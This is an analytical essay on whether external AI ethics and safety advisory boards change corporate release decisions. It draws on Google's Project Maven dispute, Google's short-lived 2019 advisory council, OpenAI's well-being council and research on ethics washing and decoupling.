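# Public pressure and corporate AI safety advisory boards: whether they change developer behaviour

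## What safety advisory boards are and how their influence can be judged

An external advisory board is a standing group of outsiders whom a company appoints to advise it on the ethics or safety of its products. The members have no decision-making power. Some companies call the group a "council" or "panel". Google, Axon (which makes Tasers and police body cameras) and OpenAI have each set one up. Members are typically academics and other professionals who keep their ordinary jobs and meet the company a few times a year. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, 2021) counts ethics principles and oversight bodies as the most widespread form of ethics work inside technology companies.

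People disagree about whether such boards change what companies do. The disagreement is often about cases where a company drops a product some months after its own advisers objected, and it is unclear whether they caused the decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI shelved an erotic mode for ChatGPT in March 2026 after its well-being council objected, but staff and investors had objected too, and engineers were struggling to build it safely. Admirers of advisory boards can cite this case as evidence of the council's influence, while sceptics can attribute the decision to the investors.

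### Advisers, committees, judges and assessors

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition covers bodies with very different powers. An internal ethics committee, such as the Institutional Review Committee at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, consists of employees, and senior management can disband it. A committee of the board of directors, such as a risk committee, is part of the company's legal governance structure, and the directors it reports to can replace senior executives. A body with binding powers makes rulings that the company has agreed in advance to carry out. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one such ethics board, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. An outside assessor, such as an audit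 firm or a team hired to find a model's weak points by attacking it, tests something and reports the result, whereas an adviser gives an opinion.

Schuett and colleagues point out that even a board whose decisions are contractually binding cannot force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of refusing is liability for breach of contract. A company that ignores an advisory board does not face even that liability. The board can try to persuade the company, and if that fails, its members can publish their objection or resign. Employees or shareholders may then take up the cause.

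Advice can work by convincing an executive or by adding to public pressure, meaning criticism or demands from staff, users, campaigners, the press, investors, courts or officials that make it harder for the company to continue on its present course. This makes it difficult to judge how much credit a board deserves, because an adviser who talks to a reporter may start an outcry that later looks like a separate cause.

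### A scale of effects

"Influence" can mean many things, and some arguments about boards are really about how much influence is enough. The relevant influence here is on the release decision, which is a company's choice to launch, delay, restrict, change or cancel a product, feature or model. For example, if a company is about to sell a talking toy that runs on a chatbot and its advisers object, one of the following could happen.

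| Effect, from weakest to strongest | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Changed wording | The company rewrites its notice to parents to state plainly that the toy records speech. |
| Added safeguard | It fits a switch that turns the microphone off. |
| Delay | It moves the launch from October to the spring and misses Christmas. |
| Restriction | It sells the toy only for children over ten. |
| Cancellation | It scraps the toy before launch. |
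| Lasting change of strategy | It gives up AI toys, and six years later, under a new chief executive, it still sells none. |

The scale ranks changes by how much the company gives up, not by how much good they do. A microphone switch on ten million toys could easily matter more than the cancellation of a toy that would have sold poorly. The levels also overlap, since an indefinite delay may turn out to be a cancellation that nobody wanted to announce. Two outcomes fall below the scale. One is override, where the company goes ahead against its board's advice, and the other is decoupling, where it keeps a visible board but leaves everyday decisions unchanged.

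Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, sorted the outcomes of 43 public disputes over AI systems in a somewhat similar way. Their categories were relief for individuals, changes to the system, wider reform of policies or services, and symbolic or negligible results. Their cases concern protests, complaints and lawsuits more than advisory boards, but their finding that victories were often partial, and that some did not last, is relevant to boards too.

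Larger changes are probably harder to attribute to a board. When a company rewords a notice, few people could have prompted the change, and somebody usually remembers who asked for it. By the time a company cancels a product, the product has cost money and embarrassed people, so the company tends to have several good reasons to cancel it.

### What would have happened otherwise

Crediting a board with a decision means comparing what the company did with what it would have done if the board had not existed or had not objected, and nobody can observe the latter.

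One half of that definition can also hold without the other. Suppose the toy company's product managers remove a feature in May because they know the advisers meet in June. The advisers never object, but their existence has changed the product. Or suppose the managers approve something riskier than they otherwise would have, because a distinguished panel makes the company look careful. This second case is close to what critics call ethics washing, which means using the language or institutions of ethics to gain reputation or avoid regulation without accepting limits on conduct. Green argues that technology ethics lends itself to this use, and that we should examine its effects in practice.

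Statistics offer limited help because there are few boards, and the companies that appoint them may differ from the ones that don't. Even a reliable average would not explain any particular case, a problem Bennett describes for statistical studies in general in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*. To explain a single event, political scientists often use process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in the light of particular hypotheses. The investigator lays out a timeline, lists possible explanations for the outcome, and works out what evidence each would have left. For Bennett, the question is who should have told whom what, when, and with what effect, if a given explanation is true. Evaluators have used the method on claims similar to those made for advisory boards. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops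 and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015), for example, describes its use to assess Oxfam's contribution to advancing universal health care in Ghana.

Traces differ in how much they can prove. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer, Straker, dies of a blow to the head. One suspect, Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon. Holmes would have had to rule out a suspect with no weapon, but carrying one proves little because many innocent people do. Collier calls this a hoop test. Failing it rules a theory out, but passing it does not confirm the theory. The stable boy had also eaten opium hidden in a curry, and only someone in Straker's household could have put it there. This is a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began in the household. It nearly proves the theory, which could still have been true without that clue. Most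 evidence is weaker than either kind and is called a straw in the wind, because it makes a theory only somewhat more or less likely.

In an addendum of 2019 Collier notes that later researchers treat these categories as matters of degree and use Bayes's rule to handle them. The rule is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the board mattered) ÷ P(evidence if it did not)

In a hypothetical example, an investigator starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a board's objection changed a decision. If it did, there is a 95 per cent chance that the records show the objection was made before the decision. If it did not, there is still a 60 per cent chance that they show this. Finding that the objection came before the decision raises the estimate to about 61 per cent, while finding that it came afterwards lowers it to about 11 per cent.

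An investigator might look for a memo, written at the time, in which an executive cancels a funded launch and gives the advisers' objection as the reason. Perhaps only 20 per cent of cases in which the board influenced the decision would leave such a memo where an investigator could find it, but no more than 1 per cent of cases in which it did not would do so. If the probability of influence starts at 50 per cent, finding the memo raises it to 95 per cent, while failing to find it lowers it only to about 45, so a missing memo is a poor reason to dismiss a board.

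### Four checks

*Did the objection come before the decision?* This hoop test is hard to apply because outsiders normally learn when a company announced a decision, not when it made one. If a board objects in February to a product that managers abandoned in January, it did not influence that decision, even if the company announces it in March. Members may also influence a company before their board exists. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) records that the company had been informally consulting many of the council's members since earlier that year.

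For this purpose, the company knew of the objection only if somebody with authority over the release knew of it. Advisers often deal with a liaison manager or a policy team, and a warning can stop there. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board is more likely to reduce risk if it has a direct channel to the directors, ideally to a risk committee. The existence of a channel is some evidence that the company knew, but a sign that the warning was sent through it, such as an agenda item or a reply, is better evidence.

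Most claims that a board changed a developer's behaviour have trouble ruling out other pressures that pushed the same way. Bennett advises looking widely for alternative explanations and then testing them all equally hard. For a cancelled product, these would include lawsuits, new laws, nervous investors, staff protest, technical failure, weak demand and a change of chief executive. Organisations withdraw AI systems quite readily without any advisers. Pi and colleagues describe four disputes that ended within the year they began, including one over a grading algorithm for British school-leavers and another over a chatbot run by an American eating-disorder charity. They attribute all four outcomes to obvious harm, a clear culprit, a cheap alternative, and pressure from coalitions and the media. Where those conditions hold, the system might have been withdrawn even if a board had not objected.

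Evidence that an investor objected does not rule out the board's influence. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. Two causes can contribute independently to the same result, a relationship that *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) labels "coincident", and in that case evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Causes can also depend on each other. For example, investors may have had only vague worries about the talking toy until a child psychologist on the panel identified a specific harm. Judging the board's influence therefore means asking whether the other pressures would have produced the same result without it, and just as soon. A board might have no effect on whether a product is cancelled but a large effect on whether that happens before it reaches a million children.

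*How long did the change last?* Duration mainly measures how large the effect was. In one of the cases that Pi and colleagues followed, officials in the US state of Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set disabled people's care budgets, and had still not fully done so by 2026. A news report from the week of a decision cannot show such a delay. Duration can also give some evidence about cause. If a company brings a product back after a lawsuit ends, while its advisers are still objecting as before, the lawsuit was probably the main reason the company had withdrawn it.

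A board can pass all four checks without its influence being proven. Timing and knowledge show only that influence is possible, and having few competing explanations makes it more likely. Near-proof requires documents, or testimony from people who were present and have no stake in the answer.

### The cases the public gets to see

Outsiders applying these checks are more likely to hear about advice that a company rejected than advice it followed. When a company changes a product before launch because of its advisers, customers don't see what changed, and the company has little reason to tell them that its original plan was worse. When advisers are overruled and resign, or describe the dispute to a journalist, the press has a conflict to report. Pi and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own collection, which relies on public sources and so favours high-profile disputes and misses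 what organisations do internally.

Companies' own accounts, by contrast, tend to emphasise advice they accepted. OpenAI credited its advisers with having "shaped the tone" of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. That is plausible, but the effect is at the lowest level of the scale, the company chose to report it, and outsiders cannot compare the message with the earlier draft. The press over-reports refusals and companies over-report acceptance, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A success rate calculated from public cases would therefore mostly reflect what was publicised.

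Defenders of advisory boards can fairly argue that boards may have real influence in private. Hopkins, drawing on experience of evaluating advocacy campaigns, writes in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* that some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders when they explain a change. An executive whom the advisers have talked out of a launch may say instead that the product wasn't ready. Board members may also keep quiet about their successes so that the company goes on consulting them. Outsiders would therefore struggle to distinguish a board with a dozen private successes from a board with none.

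Evidence could show whether a board influenced a company's decisions, though most of it sits inside companies. Dated launch plans from before and after a board meeting would show whether the plans changed. Minutes would show whether managers consulted the board while they could still change the product. If the board had influence, former advisers and former product managers, interviewed separately, should name the same changes; changes that only the advisers remember would be weaker evidence. An investigator could also compare products that the board reviewed with similar ones that the same company launched without consulting it. Lawsuits occasionally force companies to disclose internal documents, but companies resist. Pi and colleagues note that the insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what plaintiffs could see of its algorithm. Board members could also lodge a dated copy of each objection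 with a third party before the company announces its decision, which would at least establish that the objection came before the announcement.

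## How public pressure leads a company to set up a board

OpenAI announced its well-being council after a lawsuit and an official inquiry, and Google appointed an outside council on AI in 2019, the year after a staff revolt over military work. In both cases, criticism was already hurting the company when the board appeared. Judging such a board requires considering what else the company might have done, because a board is much less valuable if it replaced a product change than if the company would otherwise have stayed silent.

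### From complaint to response

Pressure builds most easily when people can tie a harm to a named company. Job applicants who accuse the software firm Workday of discrimination have struggled to do this, because Workday sells screening tools to many employers and argued that the employers make the hiring decisions. Families who say a Character.AI chatbot harmed their teenage children have an obvious company to blame. Public-interest groups coordinated several of the families' lawsuits, the press and regulators took an interest, and Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before any individual case had ended.

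By that stage managers are weighing whether giving way or holding out would do the company more damage. When campaigners objected to facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, the authorities replied that abandoning a system they had already invested in would cost more than keeping it.

All three disputes are in Pi and colleagues' collection. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier academic collections and from the press. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped at 43, when they were no longer finding new kinds of information. One researcher tagged the recurring features of every case, a method called thematic coding, and two others each checked half. The three disagreed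 over 12 cases, which they settled by finding more documents.

The coding produced six ways in which organisations respond to a challenge.

| Response | Example from Pi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. |
| Deny or play down the harm | The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of its report to regulators that a car had dragged a pedestrian. |
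| Restrict the ways to object | Google's cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, bars the company from withdrawing the service, whatever its staff demand. |
| Justify the system | Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, called the school grading algorithm "robust". |
| Keep the details secret | Non-disclosure agreements stopped elected officials from telling residents about a planned data centre. |
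| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a fine over its monitoring of workers and continued the monitoring meanwhile. |

Creating an advisory board is not one of the six, but it is closest to a small concession, though a company may also use its advisers' prestige to justify its existing product.

Pi and colleagues also identified five factors that shape how a dispute ends: how tangible the harm is and how clearly it can be traced to somebody; how broad and visible the coalition of critics is; how much the organisation would lose by yielding and whether it has an alternative; whether a court or regulator can enforce a change; and how the critics frame the problem. Strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another. The campaigns over São Paulo's metro, Project Nimbus and a pause in AI development all had numerous, well-publicised critics, but lacked the visible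 harm and easy alternative that settled four other disputes within a year. They failed to force a withdrawal because the harm lay mostly in the future and the demand threatened something the organisation cared about.

The pattern is plausible, but Pi and colleagues drew it from the same 43 cases that it explains. Those cases are publicly visible ones, not a random sample, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often pressure leads to a board or how often a board replaces something better.

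### Why a board is cheap

An advisory board costs fees, travel and some staff time, whereas changing a product can reduce revenue for as long as the product is on sale. Suppose, using invented figures, that criticism of the talking toy will cost the company $10 million if it does nothing. Removing the microphone would cost $8 million and end the criticism. Appointing a board would cost $500,000 and calm 40 per cent of the criticism, leaving $6 million of damage and a total cost of $6.5 million. The company therefore appoints the board and keeps the microphone. If it could not appoint a board, it would remove the microphone, because $8 million is less than $10 million.

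Now raise the cost of removing the microphone to $12 million. The company still appoints the board, but without one it would have done nothing at all. Here the board has displaced no reform, and any good advice it gives is a gain. More generally, if P is the cost of the pressure, C the cost of changing the product, b the cost of the board and r the share of the pressure that the board calms, a company that only minimises cost appoints a board when

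b + (1 − r) × P is less than both P and C

and the board displaces a product change only if C is also less than P. In the $8 million example, the board stops being the cheapest course once it calms less than a quarter of the criticism. Critics who want the microphone gone therefore have a reason not to welcome the board.

Managers don't know these figures in advance, so a step they can undo, such as setting up a board, is attractive. Google dissolved its 2019 council little more than a week after announcing it. Recruiting members and arranging a first meeting also take time, and meanwhile the product stays on sale and the company has an answer for reporters.

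A board may also reduce opposition to the company. Green, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, describes co-optation, in which an institution adopts some of its critics' arguments, and often wins some of the critics over, without acting on their demands or giving them a say in decisions. Movements with factions willing to work with companies are especially vulnerable to this. A critic who accepts a seat on the board has something to lose by criticising the company publicly.

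### Keeping the policy apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because the people around them regard those structures as proper, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation that lacks them looks negligent. But following them strictly can interfere with the work, so managers separate the two, a practice called decoupling, and everybody avoids inspecting the gap too closely. Managers can sincerely believe in an ethics board and still never include it in the process for launching a product.

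Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, studied corporate ethics programmes at large American companies using surveys and archival data. They distinguished practices that affect ordinary work, such as considering ethics when appraising managers, from practices that a company can easily keep separate. External pressure was associated with the easily separated practices, while commitment among top managers was associated with both kinds. This suggests that a board set up in response to public outcry will probably stay separate from ordinary work unless someone senior also wants it. It is hard to tell from surveys which came first, though, and the outcry may itself lead executives to commit.

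McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, studied what companies did after 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005. The companies made more public claims about their good works afterwards, and the increase was larger when the boycott drew more media attention. This does not show whether they also changed the conduct that had provoked the boycott. A company could announce a new board whether or not it changed its conduct.

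### Project Maven: a changed contract without a board

In late 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to label objects in drone footage. The press revealed the contract in March 2018. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). By early June the petition had more than 6,400 signatures and at least 13 people had resigned, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees*.

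Executives first defended the contract, saying the military was using Google's tools for non-offensive tasks. They also told staff it was worth "only" $9 million, although The Intercept (2019) reported that later leaks showed senior executives had hoped for $250 million a year. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

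No external advisory board was involved in this. Google formed its outside council only in late March 2019, as the contract was running out. The protesters also lacked some of the advantages that Pi and colleagues associate with quick success, since most of the harm they feared had not yet happened. But their skills were hard to replace. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes AI workers' bargaining power to a shared culture and to high demand for a limited supply of talent. Google could also give way by letting a small contract lapse.

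Google declined to comment when The Intercept (2018) reported its decision to give up Maven, so the evidence that staff influenced the decision comes from its timing and from people with inside knowledge. That evidence is still strong, because Google's executives had wanted to expand the work and no other explanation is obvious. Maven is therefore a reason to be cautious about crediting advisers in later cases where staff also objected.

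Google's concession was limited. It worked on Maven until the contract expired and did not commit to refusing other military AI contracts. In 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. He added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor.

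### What became of the promise

Within a week of the announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They included a list of applications that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them;
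- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

In the same document, Google promised to keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Fortune (2018) pointed out that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose" and whose norms counted as internationally accepted. It is debatable whether the wording would have ruled out Maven, because Maven labelled objects in footage while others decided whether to strike.

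In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google justified it by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. Google argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments to support national security. It said it would instead weigh whether benefits substantially outweighed risks and would stay consistent with international law and human rights. Senator Markey's office complained that the post never directly mentioned the removed pledges.

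The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, which is long for a voluntary promise, but it is unclear how much it restrained Google. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, writes that the Maven revolt made the company wary of defence work. Green, however, notes that within several years of leaving Maven, Google was aggressively pursuing new contracts with the Department of Defense. Google's caution seems to have faded before it changed the pledge's wording.

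Google faced pressure from its employees again in April 2026, when it agreed to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, a number that later reached about a thousand. This time management did not give in, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that Google had made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

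Refusing had also become more damaging to a company. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic rejected them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. In the toy example's terms, P had fallen since 2018 and C had risen.

The agreement says that the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a researcher who had fought the deal from inside, reports that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That can be true only of the revised version. Google (2026) also says the principles still guide its work, though it acknowledges the update. Google has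 kept the principles' name and the review process but dropped the two specific bans it introduced in response to the protest, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan described.

Staff can still win smaller concessions. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Liguori helped force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff. That concession did not affect the military contracts.

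### The ethics-washing argument

Critics can accept that a board's members are honest and its advice is sound, and still object to its effect on legislators and public debate. Legislators may feel less need to act once a company has appointed respected advisers. Public debate may also shift from whether the company should build a product to how to build it well, a change that Green sees across technology ethics. Both effects could be stronger with a sincere board than with an obviously fake one.

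In O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, AI researcher Ben Wagner called the practice "a new form of self-regulation without calling it that by name". Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another company over its work on Maven, told the reporters that oversight with no authority to restrain a company looked like it was done for the press.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti is often cited for this argument. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) draws on Bietti's work when it describes ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Bietti's position is more moderate. *Technology Ethics in Action* presents it as a middle ground between ethics washing and "ethics-bashing", which is dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it.

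Green supports the claim that boards delay regulation with an ethnographer's testimony and a historical precedent. The ethnographer, who studied Silicon Valley, routinely heard people at ethics workshops describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. The precedent is the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering while the public was calling for a say. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and attendees treated what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could judge.

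Green also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on a European Commission expert group with four ethicists among its 52 members. His task was to draft "red lines" for AI, but industry representatives had them removed. Because the group was a public body, this case shows how companies can steer discussion of ethics but is weaker evidence about boards they appoint themselves. There is much better evidence that companies hope to delay regulation than that an advisory board has delayed or weakened any law.

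### How a board could outgrow its origins

Defenders reply that a company's motive for creating a board does not determine what the board becomes. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told O'Brien and Lerman that corporate ethics efforts were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but conceded that the test would be how companies implemented them. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to join Google's 2019 council, thought companies had a practical interest in good advice because they worry about liability. Publicity can also constrain a company, because an adviser's resignation is more embarrassing when the company has loudly praised its advisers.

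McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, studied 300 large companies between 1993 and 2009. They found that companies facing repeated activist challenges adopted structures for managing social issues, largely to defend themselves. Those structures strengthened independent monitors and made the companies more accountable, and the companies then became more receptive to later challenges. This is the best evidence for defenders of advisory boards, and it is hard to reconcile with a simple account of decoupling, in which companies adopt structures without changing their practices. However, the study concerns corporate social responsibility in general, and a company can become more receptive to activists without cancelling a product. An external board may also have less influence over a company than a permanent internal structure.

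A launch announcement full of praise for the advisers does not help decide between the two accounts, because in both the company wants good press. Counting words does not help much either. Wilfley and colleagues found that only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website used "ethics" or a related word, while words such as "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. But a company can improve its reputation by talking about safety as easily as ethics, and it can behave well without mentioning either.

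How the company treats the board after press coverage fades is more revealing. If the board was mainly for show, the company will probably consult it less and bring it mostly finished products, whereas a board that is gaining influence will probably get harder questions earlier and sometimes persuade the company to give up revenue. The most persuasive evidence would be a costly product change that nobody outside the company knew about, because a desire for good publicity could not explain it.

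Researchers could also compare companies that appointed boards with companies that faced similar criticism but did not appoint one. If boards substitute for reform, the companies with boards should have changed their products less, after adjusting for how much trouble each company was in.

Testing the claim about regulation requires different evidence, mainly lobbying records and legislators' papers. These could show whether a company cited its advisers when it asked legislators to drop or soften a bill, and whether the legislators who agreed gave the same reason.

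## How membership, mandate and access limit a board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April, before the members had met. Nearly all the public argument in those nine days was about who sat on the council. Google had promised very little about the terms that would have determined how much the members could achieve, such as which projects it had to show them and who controlled the report of their discussions.

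### Google's nine-day council

Kent Walker, who announced Google's AI council at a conference, said it would review the company's projects and plans against its AI principles and write reports. The council would have no set agenda and no veto, but Walker thought the reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed eight members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former American deputy secretary of state and several computer scientists, and four meetings planned for that year, starting in April.

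Critics immediately objected to two of the other members. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that made autonomous systems for the defence industry, which made her an awkward choice so soon after the staff revolt over Project Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people.

On 30 March the privacy economist, Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he would not take up his seat. Schuett and colleagues describe this as a protest against how Google had set up the council. Acquisti wrote, more mildly, that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and inclusion in AI, and he declined to elaborate when O'Brien and Lerman asked.

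On 1 April a group of Google employees published a letter asking the company to remove James from the council. They accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that 855 employees and 143 outsiders had signed by half past five that afternoon. Three days later the organisers counted more than 2,300 employees, as The Register (2019) reported, and Google closed the whole council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

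Pressure from staff had also helped to create the council, which Google presented as an addition to its internal processes for applying the AI principles it wrote after Maven. MIT Technology Review suggested a second motive, to placate critics on the right. Sundar Pichai met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and Trump tweeted afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness". James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, recalled that the invitation had reassured her, given reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. This is only slight evidence of such a motive. If the suggestion is right, Google chose a member to satisfy conservative critics and then lost the council because of opposition from another group.

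The council closed without reviewing any product. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) writes that the first meeting would have spent a day "stress testing" a policy on face recognition that Google had already drafted. Bryson, one of the eight members, wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as from their posture, laughter or how they hold a pen on a tablet. A good answer might have closed a gap in the policy. But Walker had already told the conference that Google was choosing not to supply face recognition technology, so the most obvious restriction was in place before the council existed. Bryson believes the closure left people less safe, including the disadvantaged groups the protesters wanted to protect. That depends on how Google would have responded to a day of criticism, which is unknown.

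### Should a board include people its critics find offensive?

Google told Bryson that it had looked for people from a broad range of backgrounds who knew things its own staff did not, and who would speak bluntly but change their minds when they learned something. On this view, advisers Google would happily have hired would mostly repeat what its employees already thought. Bryson adds that Google never meant the council to be an ethics board, so not every member needed to know about ethics. James made the more political argument that conservatives also depend on Google's search engine and YouTube, and that members who disagreed with her would have had the chance to question her.

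Bryson also pointed readers to *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, a 2019 study which found that politically mixed groups of Wikipedia editors tended to write better articles than one-sided groups. This gives some support for a board with broad membership, but Wikipedia editors work together for months and can undo one another's changes, whereas Google's advisers would have met four times.

The staff had a more specific objection to James than her conservatism. One of the letter's drafters told MIT Technology Review that she denied that trans people exist, while James professed "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". Some AI systems had already misidentified transgender people, so the dispute concerned harms that the council might have had to assess. The protesters wanted Google to give seats to people from the groups most exposed to those harms. Joy Buolamwini,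 founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued for something similar in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, which collected advice from experts after the closure. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained instead that the council contained only one philosopher. He pointed out that a company would raise serious doubts if it set up a council on AI law with a single lawyer.

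The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A range of views helps a board find flaws, because people with the same assumptions tend to miss the same problems. A seat also gives its holder standing, and one employee wrote on an internal forum that James did not deserve "a Google-legitimized platform". The case for a range of views seems sound, but it does not establish that James should have had one of only eight seats. Google could have appointed a different conservative or asked James for written comments on particular policies.

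Google made its choice harder to defend by not explaining it. Irina Raicu, who directed an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted that the company had announced the members without giving its criteria. Bryson, who supported the council, made much the same complaint to The Register. Even the members learned late who the others were, and Bryson admits putting off looking them up. If Google had published its criteria and a provisional list in February, the objections to James would probably have come while it could still replace one person without much embarrassment.

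### Appointment, pay and time

Schuett and colleagues use Google's council to illustrate how a poor choice of first members can end a board. They go through the main choices in designing a board and reason about how each might affect its ability to reduce risk. Their paper is conceptual and does not test whether some designs changed more decisions than others, but it is useful for working out how a company could keep a board while avoiding its influence.

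A company can limit a board by controlling appointments. It can wait for a critic's term to end and then pick someone milder, and short terms make the wait shorter. The eight members of Google's board would have served only until the end of 2019. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members, and that the board should choose their successors.

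Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. A company should never be able to remove members for the substantive positions they take. Without such a rule, a member who wants to object to a launch may keep quiet for fear of losing the seat. But the same rule could have prevented Google from removing James for her views, as its staff asked. Because the rule also protects badly chosen members, the initial appointments matter even more.

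Existing boards vary widely in size, meetings and pay. Most of the figures below come from Schuett and colleagues. Futurism reported that Google's council was unpaid. The details for DeepMind Health, a medical unit of Google's AI laboratory, come from the unit and its reviewers.

| Board | Members | Meetings | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 council | 8 | 4 planned, none held | None |
| Axon's first ethics board | 11 | 2 a year, with contact in between | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting and travel |
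| DeepMind Health's reviewers | 9 | Regular meetings through the year | None at first, then £6,157 a year |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | 1 a year, plus special meetings | Reportedly a six-figure salary |

An Axon adviser who attended both meetings would therefore have earned $15,000 a year. Low pay restricts who can serve. Julian Huppert, who chaired DeepMind Health's reviewers, told Quartz that working unpaid had become "unsustainable" for some of them. Those who can afford to continue often have a secure job and a tolerant employer. High pay, however, may make members hesitate to annoy the company that pays them. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as the trust that Meta pays into several years in advance.

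Time may matter more than money. Google expected the face recognition policy to take up about a quarter of the time it wanted from each member that year. At that rate the council could have examined four subjects in 2019, and Google had far more than four AI projects. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products when engineers revise their work continually. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny can fill those meetings with general questions about fairness and never discuss the product it is about to launch. Famous advisers make this easier because they have little time to spare and their names are good publicity even if they don't read the papers.

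### Which decisions reach the board, and when

Walker told reporters that Google wanted its advisers to choose their own topics and would "see what agenda they want to set", according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. But advisers cannot ask to discuss a project they have never heard of. If managers choose what to refer, they can send the board only the products they feel comfortable about. Axon announced plans for a Taser-armed drone without first consulting its board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

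Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could advise directors on research priorities, partnerships and investors, interpret the company's ethics principles, or oversee particular releases. One of their options for meetings is an agreed list of events that require one, such as the release of a new model. The wording of such a list greatly affects how easily a company can avoid consulting its board. A toy company that must refer "any feature that records a child's voice" cannot easily justify withholding one. If it must refer "features that raise significant ethical concerns", the managers who want to launch a feature also decide whether the concerns are significant.

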